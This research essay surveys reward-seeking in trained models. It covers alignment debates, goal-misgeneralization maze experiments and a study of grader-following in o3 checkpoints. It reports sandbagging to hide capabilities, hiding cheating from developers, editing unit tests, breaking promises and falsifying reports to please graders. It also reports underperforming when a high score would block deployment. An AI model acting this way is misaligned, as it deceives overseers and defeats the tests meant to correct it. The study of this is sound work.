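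Terminal training-gamers and schemers behave differently when a high score would harm the schemer's further aim. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers want to know whether a model can hack a certain computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. They can easily check the result, so they give full reward for success. A terminal training-gamer will hack the computer if it can, whereas a schemer might fail on purpose to hide its capabilities. If seizing control of the reward process would take at least six months, a policy that pursues reward only within a one-week episode has no reason to start.

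*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* suggests that pretraining could encourage a policy to seek reward for a wider "self" than the present episode, because web text usually refers to an AI system by one name, as if all its conversations belonged to a single individual. Training might discourage this wider aim when episodes interact, for example when a model cheats on a task and a separate episode rewards it for honestly reporting what it did. A policy that seeks reward only for the present episode reports the cheating, while one that seeks reward for all its copies might hide it so that the developers don't fix the flaw, and so get a lower score for the report. Assuming that a near-future model is some kind of reward-seeker, the essay tentatively gives a 55 per cent probability that it seeks reward only for the present episode. It divides the rest between policies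 with the wider aim that hide it during training (25 per cent) and those that don't (20 per cent).

### When training gives no push towards reward

The main reply to these arguments is that a policy already performing well for other reasons gets no gradient towards pursuing reward. Suppose a policy does every task perfectly because it has learned to do what users ask. Episodes in which it thinks about its grader earn no more than the rest, so the average update doesn't favour them. In the toy model, s_R − s_L is then zero, and adding environments makes no difference. If the policy never thinks about its grader, p is zero and so is the update, even when reward-seeking would score higher.

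Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes two effects that support this reply. Learning can be "rich-get-richer", meaning that the strategies a model tries early influence which solution it ends up with. Reward functions also leave much of a model's thinking undetermined, as in the button and lamp example. Both effects give a motive the model has before reinforcement learning a good chance of surviving it.

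The reply is weaker when graders make mistakes. Suppose that, because of these mistakes, a model that does what users ask averages 0.98, while one that attends to the grader averages 1. In the toy model, the push towards reward-seeking is a twentieth of what it would be with a gap of 0.4, but it isn't zero, and it adds up across environments if the habit transfers. The model could learn narrower habits that close the gap first. If the same flaw occurs in every programming test, the model can learn one trick for it and then has no need to work out what the grader will accept. If every grader has a different flaw, the model would have to learn a separate trick for each, while predicting what the grader will accept could work for all of them.

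The reply also assumes that the model has already mastered its tasks. A model learns nothing from a task it always solves, so developers have a reason to keep adding harder ones. On those, thinking about the grader might help from the start, for example by leading the model to check its answer against the likely marking scheme. Pressure towards simpler or less computation could also change a policy's motives, even when every episode earns full reward.

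The same argument applies to reward-seeking once it is established. A policy that gets full marks by pursuing high scores receives no gradient towards pursuing the task itself. If pretraining on stories about AI systems that chase reward leads a model to pursue reward early on, as Turner now thinks possible, then even a perfectly accurate grader might not remove that tendency.

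## Whether a loss function states a goal beyond its training data

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked on a forum for alignment researchers, "What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?" He was trying to picture GPT-3 failing to pursue its training objective. Presumably it would do worse on that objective in use than in training. That comparison requires the base objective (the criterion used to score policies in training) to apply to inputs outside the training data. Christiano makes the same assumption when he expects a policy selected for low loss to get low loss in new environments.

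Kokotajlo considered several possibilities for what GPT-3's objective is. It might be to predict the next word in any text, or to do so on the assumption that the text is typical of the internet in 2019 or is a random draw from GPT-3's training set. He also asked whether the objective was the score a system actually receives, which for GPT-3 would be the loss that a program computes.

Suppose someone gives GPT-3 the opening of a 2023 newspaper article about men's football, "The World Cup holders,", and the next word in the article is "Argentina". In 2019 the holders were France. Suppose one policy gives "France" a probability of 0.9, "Argentina" 0.02 and "who" 0.08, matching how often each word followed this opening on the web in 2019. Another policy swaps the figures for the two countries.

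| Candidate objective | Loss of the policy that favours "France" | Loss of the policy that favours "Argentina" |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next word of this article | 3.91 | 0.11 |
| Predict the next word as if this were typical web text from 2019 (average loss) | 0.38 | 3.72 |
| Predict the next word as if this were a random draw from the training set | Undefined if the opening never occurs there | Undefined if the opening never occurs there |
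| Obtain a low loss in fact | None, because no program computes a loss | None, because no program computes a loss |

If a user made up the opening of an article, even the goal "predict the next word" has no correct answer, because no article exists to contain the next word. Kokotajlo noted that a deployed system aiming to actually obtain a low loss could get a score only by persuading people to start training it again.

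He thought the random draw from the training set came closest to what OpenAI had done. But if the objective is undefined outside that set, GPT-3 can't fail to pursue it there. One reader agreed but didn't see this as a problem. On this view, there is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received for text it never trained on, only about what signal it would have received if developers had trained it on that text. For the football article, that signal would be the loss on "Argentina". For the user's invented sentence, the developers would first have to decide what comes next.

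Kokotajlo then tried to use this ambiguity to challenge the expectation that a trained model will simply pursue what its developers trained it for. He would ask people who expect this which objective they mean, and whether training might have produced a model that pursues one of the others instead. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the objective is obvious, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 pursues any of these objectives.

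The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, even though a reward function is often a program that engineers can run on new situations. The corridor's reward program returns a reward wherever the coin is. Suppose the programmer, knowing that the coin would always be in cell 9, had instead written "reward 1 if the agent is in cell 9". Every reward in training would have been the same, and so would every update and the finished agent. Nothing in the agent can therefore depend on which program the programmer wrote, even though the two can give different rewards once someone moves the coin.

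### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers often divide the task of giving a system the right goal into two parts. Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended the outer alignment problem, because it lies between the machine learning system and the people outside it. They call the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective that guides a network's own search the inner alignment problem, because it lies within the system.

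In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger's outer alignment question is whether we would be happy with a model that tried to optimise the given loss or reward, if training did produce one. One can ask this without believing that it would.

To illustrate the inner problem, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective is a reward of 1 for reaching a door. The agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. If it goes to a blue door, it is robustly aligned, meaning that its objective agrees with the base objective in new conditions as well as old ones. If it goes to the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned, because its objective agreed with the base objective only on past data.

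The programmer of this maze could also have written "reward 1 for reaching something red" and trained the same agent. Going to the red objects would then have counted as robust alignment. So whether the agent is inner-aligned can depend on a line of code that made no difference to its training. This is acceptable if we read the line as a record of what the programmer wanted, but misleading if we read it as a goal that the agent acquired in training and then distorted.

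Real failures can be hard to classify as inner or outer misalignment. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* describes a question-answering system that is rewarded for correct answers and kidnaps people to force them to ask it easy questions. A reward that penalised kidnapping would have discouraged this, which suggests an outer failure. But rewarding correct answers seems right for a system whose only job is to answer questions, so the fault may lie in what the system learned. In a related case, a participant in the discussion *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?* counts a loss that a model can hack as an outer failure, arguing that the ways of hacking a loss are part of its specification.

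Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* classifies failures by their cause, which doesn't require anyone to apply the reward function to new situations. A failure is outer if the policy misbehaves mainly because it received incorrect rewards in training. It is inner if the policy misbehaves mainly because of its inductive biases, the tendencies that make a network learn one pattern rather than another from the same data. Running to red objects is then an inner failure whichever line the programmer wrote, since every reward the agent received was correct. Basing the classification on what happened in training is an improvement, but causes are rarely so easy to separate. One could equally blame the choice of training mazes for this failure, since including a few blue doors would also have prevented it.

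### A loss "aligned with" writing good novels

Turner objects to the whole division. In his essay on the usages of "loss", he imagines someone claiming that a loss function is perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels, and asks what he should expect to observe. The claim could mean that an agent can get a low physical loss only if it has actually written a good novel. It could mean that, in some mathematical idealisation of the problem, the loss is minimised only when the output is text of the kind found in good novels. Or it could mean that training a model with this loss, in a particular set-up, produces one that people can easily prompt to write well.

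With ordinary cross-entropy on a library of admired novels, a program can record a low loss when the model only predicts the words of *Middlemarch*, so low physical loss doesn't require the model to write a good new novel. The claim that the mathematical minimum requires good writing depends on which distribution the theorist has in mind, as Turner remarks. It holds if the distribution contains only good novels, but not if it also contains prompts from people who want a bad limerick. Whether training would produce a model that writes well is a question for experiment, and the answer depends on the network and the amount of data as well as the loss.

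Turner develops the objection in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* by comparing a loss function to a sculptor's chisel. A loss matters for the network it helps produce, and it doesn't have to embody the goal that developers want the network to have, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue.

One reader of the earlier essay thought that a loss for good novels could exist if a panel of people read and scored each novel. Scoring would take as long as the reading, and the scores would have no gradient, so they would be a reward rather than a loss. Developers could then train a second network to predict the panel's scores and use it as a fast substitute. Another reader replied that it may take years for anyone to know that a novel is great. A more basic limitation is that, although the second network returns a score for any text, its score for text unlike anything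 the panel read depends on how the network happens to generalise.

### Byrnes's defence and Hubinger's alternative

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agrees with much of Turner's complaint. He describes a circuit in the brainstem that triggers reward when a person tastes something sweet. Byrnes says the circuit "wants" neither sweet food nor a sweet taste on the tongue, because it only turns an input into an output. But a programmer who writes a reward function does intend something, and Byrnes thinks it useful to distinguish two ways the result can fall short of that intention.

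He calls it an outer failure when the system is rewarded for doing the wrong thing, and an inner failure when it is rewarded for doing the right thing for the wrong reason. In the maze, an agent rewarded for reaching a red box shows outer failure, while an agent rewarded for reaching a red door shows inner failure if it goes there because the door is red. If the reward already matches the right behaviour, replacing it with another reward for outward behaviour can only make things worse, so the programmer should change something else, such as the training environment.

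Byrnes limits this defence to systems that choose between plans using a learned value function and are rewarded for what they do rather than what they think. Even a perfect reward function isn't enough for these systems, because the learned estimates can differ from the reward in situations unlike those in training. A critic in the same discussion objected that "internalising the reward" has no definite meaning in such situations, because many sets of preferences fit the same rewards. Byrnes agreed in spirit and said he classes this problem as ambiguity in the reward signal.

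The two failures Byrnes describes both happen during training, so to distinguish them a programmer only has to say what the right behaviour was and what the right reason for it would have been. The reward function doesn't have to state a goal for situations outside training. Turner would still prefer plainer names, such as "bad action rewarded", because "outer alignment" carries older associations, but he and Byrnes have little substantive disagreement on this point. Byrnes also denies that researchers should look for separate solutions to the two problems, as the names might encourage them to do.

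Hubinger told Kokotajlo that he was asking the wrong question about GPT-3. He wants developers to give a training story instead, which has two parts. The training goal describes the model they hope to get and how it should work. The training rationale explains why they believe this training will produce that model rather than another. Hubinger reserves the terms "outer" and "inner", which he helped to introduce, for cases in which developers actually want a model that optimises a specified objective. People usually don't hope for that from a language model. Most of the optimism about these models rests on their generalising in some better way than by optimising predictive accuracy, so saying that they may not optimise it is true but unhelpful.

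For the football prompt, a training goal might be a model that answers "France, as of 2019". None of the candidate objectives in the table favours this answer. The rationale would have to explain why pretraining on undated web text, perhaps followed by examples of careful answers, would lead a model to answer this way.

Kokotajlo liked the proposal but worried about how people would use it. A philosopher can easily find differences between an objective written in code and human values, so its designers have to admit that the outer problem remains unsolved. A training story is looser, and he expected many developers to tell one that amounts to "it just does what I meant". Another participant replied that people already fool themselves this way, and that stating the story at least makes this visible. I think Kokotajlo's worry applies mainly to the rationale.

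A goal as specific as "answers 'France, as of 2019'" is easy to check, but a developer can offer a rationale without saying what evidence would count against it.

### Rewards that mix ends with means

A reward function that returns a number for every situation may still specify the wrong goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies one way this happens. Suppose an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them but the assistant records vegetables as something she values for themselves, it will cook more of them, when it could have looked for a healthier ice cream.

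The main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay there, or move on to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large number M, and then return to the common state.

With ε at 0.01 and M at 20, a full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the most any policy can earn. The worst policy is to stay at the instrumental goal, which earns −1 per step. Suppose the reward function is correct except that it gives 1 instead of −1 at the instrumental goal. Staying there then earns 1 per step, while the circuit earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, so the policy that maximises this reward stays at the instrumental goal for ever. Any reward there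 above about 0.2, a hundredth of the reward for the terminal goal, has the same effect.

Marklund and colleagues define the mixture precisely. Leaving aside changes of scale and constant shifts, a faulty reward function r̂ mixes ends with means to degree β if

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V*

Here r is the true reward, and V* is the value of a state, meaning how much reward an optimal policy can expect from that state onwards compared with its long-run average. With the numbers above, a β of just over 0.06 is enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal. The paper proves that in this example any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, leads to the worst possible policy if M is large enough and ε small enough.

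Learned reward functions are prone to this because of how people make choices. In a common method, a person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the program fits a reward function on the assumption that the person added up the rewards within each clip. But people also consider where a clip leaves the agent. A clip that ends beside the goal looks better than one that ends far away, even if neither has earned any reward. Marklund and colleagues show that if the clips are single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, then with enough data the fitted reward function is V* plus a constant. With longer clips, the fitted function is only partly V*.

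The closest real case Marklund and colleagues give comes from a 2018 experiment by other researchers with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player must use a ladder to reach a key. The reward function learned from human feedback gave high scores for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. Their theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state example, and they expect real reward functions to fit their definition loosely at best. The theorem also concerns policies that maximise the faulty reward, and training may stop well before it produces such a policy. Engineers who write rewards for progress by hand can avoid the problem with a 1999 method that adds such rewards without changing which policies are better. For example, if the agent gets a reward of 1 for stepping onto the rung and −1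 for stepping off it, it gains nothing by standing still.

A policy can learn to pursue a means as an end, even when the reward function rewards only the end. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return. In Byrnes's terms, the agent had learned the wrong motive from correct rewards.

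### Moving the coin and the cheese

In CoinRun, the best-known experiment of this kind, the agents that ran past the coin could have learned to move right, but they could also have learned to head for the tall wall at the end of the level. Both behaviours led to the coin throughout training. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured the first explanation.

That result concerns the actor, the part of the system that chooses actions. The training method, PPO, also trains a critic, which estimates future reward and supplies the baseline for the updates. The critic learned a different proxy, based on location. The same rewards therefore led the actor and the critic to track different things, neither of which was the coin.

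*CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels when the coin was no longer always at the end, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small lead may come from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. If so, a lead over a baseline is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing the coin at all.

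The paper also describes an agent trained with a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which kept learning in the test levels but received no information about reward there. This agent turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. An agent can learn from levels without rewards that the coin and the right-hand end are different things, but not which of the two the designers meant. A method that picks the coin must therefore get that preference from somewhere else, such as an assumption built into the algorithm.

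Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and varied where the coin could appear during training. When it could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, the agent learned to get coins anywhere in the level. It didn't learn to look for coins only near the right-hand end, although the training data were also consistent with that policy.

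Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, these agents still went to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese appearing in a region of the corner from 1 to 16 squares wide. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

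In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of these networks, which had 3.5 million parameters and was trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. Always predicting that it would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time, while a simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4 per cent. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps needed to get there, so the network was more likely to go to cheese just behind a wall than the length of the walk would suggest.

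About halfway through the network, its activations (the numbers it computes for a given input) form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid corresponding to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. To check that the network used them, they replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the choice point changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the network mostly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

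The researchers then edited the channels by hand. When they set a single activation, out of 32,768, to +5.5, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. The edits worked better for some targets than others, and worse the further a target was from the route to the top right corner. The researchers measured success by the typical probability, per step, that the network would follow the direct path to the target. In small mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find.

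This is much better evidence of a goal than the corridor agent's behaviour, because the maze network represents where the cheese is, and changing that representation changes where the network goes. But the network also tends to head for the top-right corner, and which tendency prevails depends on the maze. Its training plausibly explains both. Heading for the top right was always a good start, but the cheese could be in any of 25 squares, so the network also had to find it once it was close. Rewarding the network for reaching cheese produced both habits but no rule for mazes in which they conflict.

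### What training data can and cannot fix

In CoinRun, the reward program still applies after the coin moves, so it is clear what the program would reward. That is not clear in another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way. They call this a misgeneralised goal only if the agent was meant to collect lines. In *What is inner alignment?*, Jan Leike grants that it is in a way unreasonable to expect the policy to know how it should generalise in this experiment, but he is concerned that it then competently pursues whatever it did learn.

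Training data can rule out a goal if some example earns reward without meeting the goal, or meets the goal without earning reward. Suppose every rewarded object in the red-door mazes is a tall red door. Choosing one or more of those three properties gives seven possible goals, such as "reach something red" or "reach a tall door", and all seven fit the data. If the programmer adds tall blue doors that earn reward, the four goals that mention red no longer fit. If the programmer instead adds short red boxes that earn nothing, the data also becomes more varied, but only the goal "reach something red" is ruled out.

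More data of the same kind cannot rule out a goal that agrees with the reward on every example of that kind. No training data can rule out "reach whatever the program rewards", because the program's output is the data. The network's inductive biases determine which of the remaining goals it learns. These biases favoured colour over shape in the maze with the gem, and coins in general over coins near the right-hand end in Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun. A training set can therefore produce the intended goal without logically implying it, and developers can find out whether it did by testing the policy in situations where the remaining goals lead to different behaviour.

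They can do this only for differences they think of and can stage. They can easily paint a door blue, but no dataset collected in 2019 could have included an article from 2023, so GPT-3's training data could not settle whether it should continue the football article with "France" or "Argentina". Settling that requires someone to decide what the model is for.

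## Whether language models act on what they think their grader rewards

No training data can rule out the goal of doing whatever the grader rewards, so a model's high scores can't show whether it has that goal. To find out, a researcher would have to make the model believe that the grader rewards something different from what the developers want, and then see which it acts on.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published an experiment of this kind with OpenAI in July 2026. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader internally and acts on its beliefs about what earns a good score. The corridor agent doesn't count, however high its return, because it represents no grader. A monitor that watches a deployed model counts as a grader. The definition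 covers models that seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model can also be reward-seeking on only some kinds of task. For example, it might think about its grader when it writes code for unit tests but not when it chats.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The easiest way to give a model a belief about its grader is to put it in the prompt. In one of the team's tests, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, answered 4. (A checkpoint is a copy of the network that developers save partway through training.)

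Prompts are an unreliable way to test this because a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test. In one published transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. That choice could reflect loyalty to the user or an attempt to please whoever was marking the test.

Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning. Using the same next-token loss as pretraining, they trained models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and textbooks written as if some claim were true. A model can then draw on the claim as background knowledge. The documents described what various parties prefer but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, because a model might simply have copied that behaviour.

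Most of the invented preferences concerned Python style. A programmer can build a list with a comprehension, which is a single expression, or with a for-loop, which adds items one by one. Text can go in single or double quotes. Code can catch errors and carry on, or stop at the first one. None of these choices has a right answer, so there is little reason for a model to switch apart from the invented preference.

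The first version of the experiment failed because it told each model about the preference of only one party. When the researchers tested models they had trained to please a particular party, the models' style shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' written reasoning showed that they were inferring one party's preferences from another's, which Højmark and colleagues call belief transfer. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional European Union regulation that required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Belief transfer would also spoil a test of reward-seeking, because a model devoted to its users could learn that graders reward comprehensions and infer that users like them too.

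They solved the problem by setting two parties against each other and finetuning two copies of the model. In the documents for one copy, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops. The other copy gets the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

Here R is the rate at which the model's code has feature f, such as comprehensions. G_f means that the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means that the opposing party prefers the alternative. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −100. A model that ignores both and writes comprehensions 70 per cent of the time has a gap of zero. If mentioning comprehensions in the documents merely made the model write them more often, the increase would occur in both copies and cancel out.

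When averaging over tasks, the researchers convert each rate to log-odds, ln[R/(1 − R)], before subtracting. A feature that already appears in 98 per cent of programs can rise by only two percentage points, so a gap in points would understate the grader's influence. A tenfold increase in the odds takes a rate from 50 to 91 per cent, or from 98 to 99.8 per cent, and adds about 2.3 to the log-odds in both cases. Rates of 0 or 100 per cent would give infinite log-odds, so the researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count.

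The opposing parties were users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and the invented EU law, which was included as a party the model had little reason to care about. Each party had about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, on each preference, so the two sides in any pair had equal weight in training.

### Models with a known preference

To check whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues needed models whose aims they already knew. They made three from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. First they put the model in workspaces where users, graders and the leadership wanted incompatible things, and told it which party to please. They kept the runs in which it did so, had it rewrite its reasoning to present pleasing that party as its own aim, and trained on the results.

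On a set of 100 short Python tasks, the gap favoured the party that each of the three models was trained to please. When the grader was set against users, for example, the model trained to please graders had a gap of 81 points on comprehensions. On three more complicated sets of tasks, the method still identified the models loyal to the grader and to the leadership, but not the model trained to please users, whose average gaps slightly favoured the grader.

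Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the training to please users was the least successful of the three. Even so, the gaps in the user-trained model had moved towards users compared with the original. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the evidence better supports using the method to compare versions of a model than to measure in absolute terms whom a model obeys.

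### The gap during o3's training

The team then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style features and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over all tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three opposing parties grew between the early and late checkpoints. The estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000 in all three cases. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If reinforcement learning had only made the model more responsive to any party in the documents, the grader would have had no special advantage.

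The gap between grader and users clearly grew on the short Python tasks, but it more likely shrank on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, where the probability that it had grown was 0.171. On ten sets of tasks with a conflict relevant to safety, such as whether to disable a monitor, the probability of growth exceeded 0.95 in 20 of 30 comparisons.

Nobody is harmed by the wrong kind of quotation mark, so the researchers also tested honesty. In this scenario, the model can finish a coding task only with a certain editing tool. A supervisor will grant the necessary rights only if the model promises never to use the tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse. The researchers ran each copy about 300 times and recorded how often it broke its promise:

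| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.21 |

The 87 per cent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so the model was already dishonest before it learned that the grader rewards finishing the task. Its behaviour changed much more when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. One explanation is that the late checkpoint already assumed that its grader rewarded finishing the task, as graders of code usually do, so only the documents about honesty contradicted its assumption.

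Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break promises much less often than it originally did. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. The same documents had little effect on the late checkpoint as long as the grader rewarded completing the task, even though half of them described a leadership that condemned broken promises. The late checkpoint was also the more honest of the two when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Its behaviour, good or bad, depended on the grader much more than the early checkpoint's did.

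The researchers found the same pattern in a scenario where the model files safety reports for a company and faces penalties unless it falsifies the numbers. The gap was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

### Training a model to cheat

A coding model can learn to skip difficult tests without learning to act on what it thinks its grader rewards. Turner's view that most observed cheating is specification gaming rests on this possibility. If cheating is always a narrow habit, training a model to cheat should not make it follow graders' preferences on unrelated matters, such as quotation marks.

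Redwood Research supplied two models for testing this. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another model with published weights, on coding tasks that rewarded any submission that passed the unit tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured the models' gaps with the same documents as before, which contain no mention of test editing or any other exploit.

For comprehensions in the short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood Research independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b took to cheating more strongly than Kimi did. The other style features gave similar results on these tasks. The gaps were generally larger in the cheating models on the other sets of tasks too, though Kimi's results on the promise-breaking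 tasks were too noisy to interpret.

This is evidence that learning to cheat can make a model more sensitive to graders in general, at least if it cheats as readily as this one. But the small change in Kimi K2.5 suggests that a model can learn the exploit while its other behaviour still depends little on what graders reward.

The documents were supposed to change only the model's beliefs, but they seem to have changed how it cheats as well. After finetuning on them, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b edited the tests in only 2 per cent of runs, no more often than the original. It still got an impossible test to pass in 39 per cent of runs, against 16 per cent for the original, usually by writing a special case into its program. Any conclusion about the original model assumes that such side effects do not cause the gap.

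### Remembering the grader or preferring it

A late checkpoint might have a larger gap because it remembers the documents about the grader more often. Suppose a model follows the grader's preference whenever it remembers it, never remembers what users prefer, and otherwise writes comprehensions 70 per cent of the time. If it remembers the grader's preference in 10 per cent of runs, the two copies write comprehensions 73 and 63 per cent of the time, a gap of 10 points. If it remembers in half of all runs, the rates are 85 and 35 per cent and the gap is 50 points, even though the model is no more likely to follow the preference once it remembers it.

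Højmark and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning and found that later checkpoints generally referred to the invented preferences more often. On the ten safety-related sets of tasks, among the runs with the longest reasoning, the share that did so rose from about 1 per cent at the early checkpoint to 11 per cent at the late one. In the four original sets, nearly all such references were to the grader's preferences. The models almost never mentioned the preferences attributed to users, the leadership or EU law, although they could usually answer direct questions about them.

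To control for this, the researchers recalculated the gap using only runs in which the model recalled at least one of the two parties' preferences and got neither wrong. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opposing party. But this filter kept very few runs from the early checkpoint (at most 1.1 per cent on each of the ten added sets). It also kept runs in which the model recalled only the grader's preference. In those runs, the model didn't mention a conflict, so it wasn't choosing the grader over anyone.

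Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include thinking about the grader more often, so better recall doesn't make the result spurious. But better recall does weaken the stronger claim that the model knowingly sides with the grader against its developers. A transcript of the promise-breaking scenario is better evidence for that claim. In it, a late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that its grader would run unit tests, and broke the promise. The researchers picked this transcript by hand, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

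The invented preferences are also odd. A model might find it plausible that a grader checks quotation marks but absurd that OpenAI's leadership does, and so discount what it learned about the leadership. This could inflate the gap at any one checkpoint. It would explain the gap's growth only if the late checkpoint found the leadership's preferences less believable, relative to the grader's, than the early one did. When the researchers asked both checkpoints to rate the documents' realism from 1 to 20, the late one's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower for all four parties. They call this weak evidence, because a model's opinion of a document it is reading may differ from how much it believes what it learned in training.

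Højmark and colleagues also looked for signs that the models doubted the documents. In about 80,000 runs, they found one in which a model wondered whether the information about graders was a red herring. However, a model could have doubts without writing them down. The researchers are also uncertain whether the method will work on more capable models.

Another possible explanation is that o3 associates code with graders. As its programming improved, its reasoning may have involved tests and reviews more often, and a grader is more closely related to those than a chief executive is. The researchers suggest comparing the grader with PEP 8, the official Python style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code, but they haven't yet done so. The growth on the safety-related tasks counts somewhat against this explanation, though those tasks also asked the model to write Python.

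Most of the tasks were short, and all the evidence of growth comes from a single training run. Each reported rate comes from a single finetuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates stayed within 4 points of one another, though the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80 per cent. Variation that small can't explain a gap of 78 points, but it could matter for some of the small changes in Kimi K2.5.

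### What safety training changes

OpenAI gave o3 safety training after the late checkpoint and before release, which might have led the model to act on what developers and users want instead of what the grader rewards. The nearest evidence about a released model comes from the original gpt-oss-120b, which still had a gap of 33 points on comprehensions after safety training. Højmark and colleagues did not run their honesty test on that model.

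An OpenAI study published in March 2026 followed o3's written reasoning through to release. Its two authors examined metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario it has been given, for example by considering whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. This counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the feedback or oversight, or doesn't decide whether it is in training or in use.

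During the same run of reinforcement learning, metagaming increased on both safety tests and tests of ability. On safety tests, the share of attempts in which o3 remarked that it was probably in a safety test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training run included no safety tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming increased steadily in the scenario with falsified reports while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

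In a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, its reasoning about being evaluated rose sharply over training. When the researchers changed the rule so that a low score would block deployment, this reasoning didn't rise significantly. The model seems to have reasoned about the evaluation mainly when it might have an incentive to underperform.

The effects of safety training varied widely between scenarios. When o3 had to admit that it couldn't finish an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent between the late checkpoint and the released model. In the test where a high score blocked deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. In the scenario with the falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions fell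 from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent.

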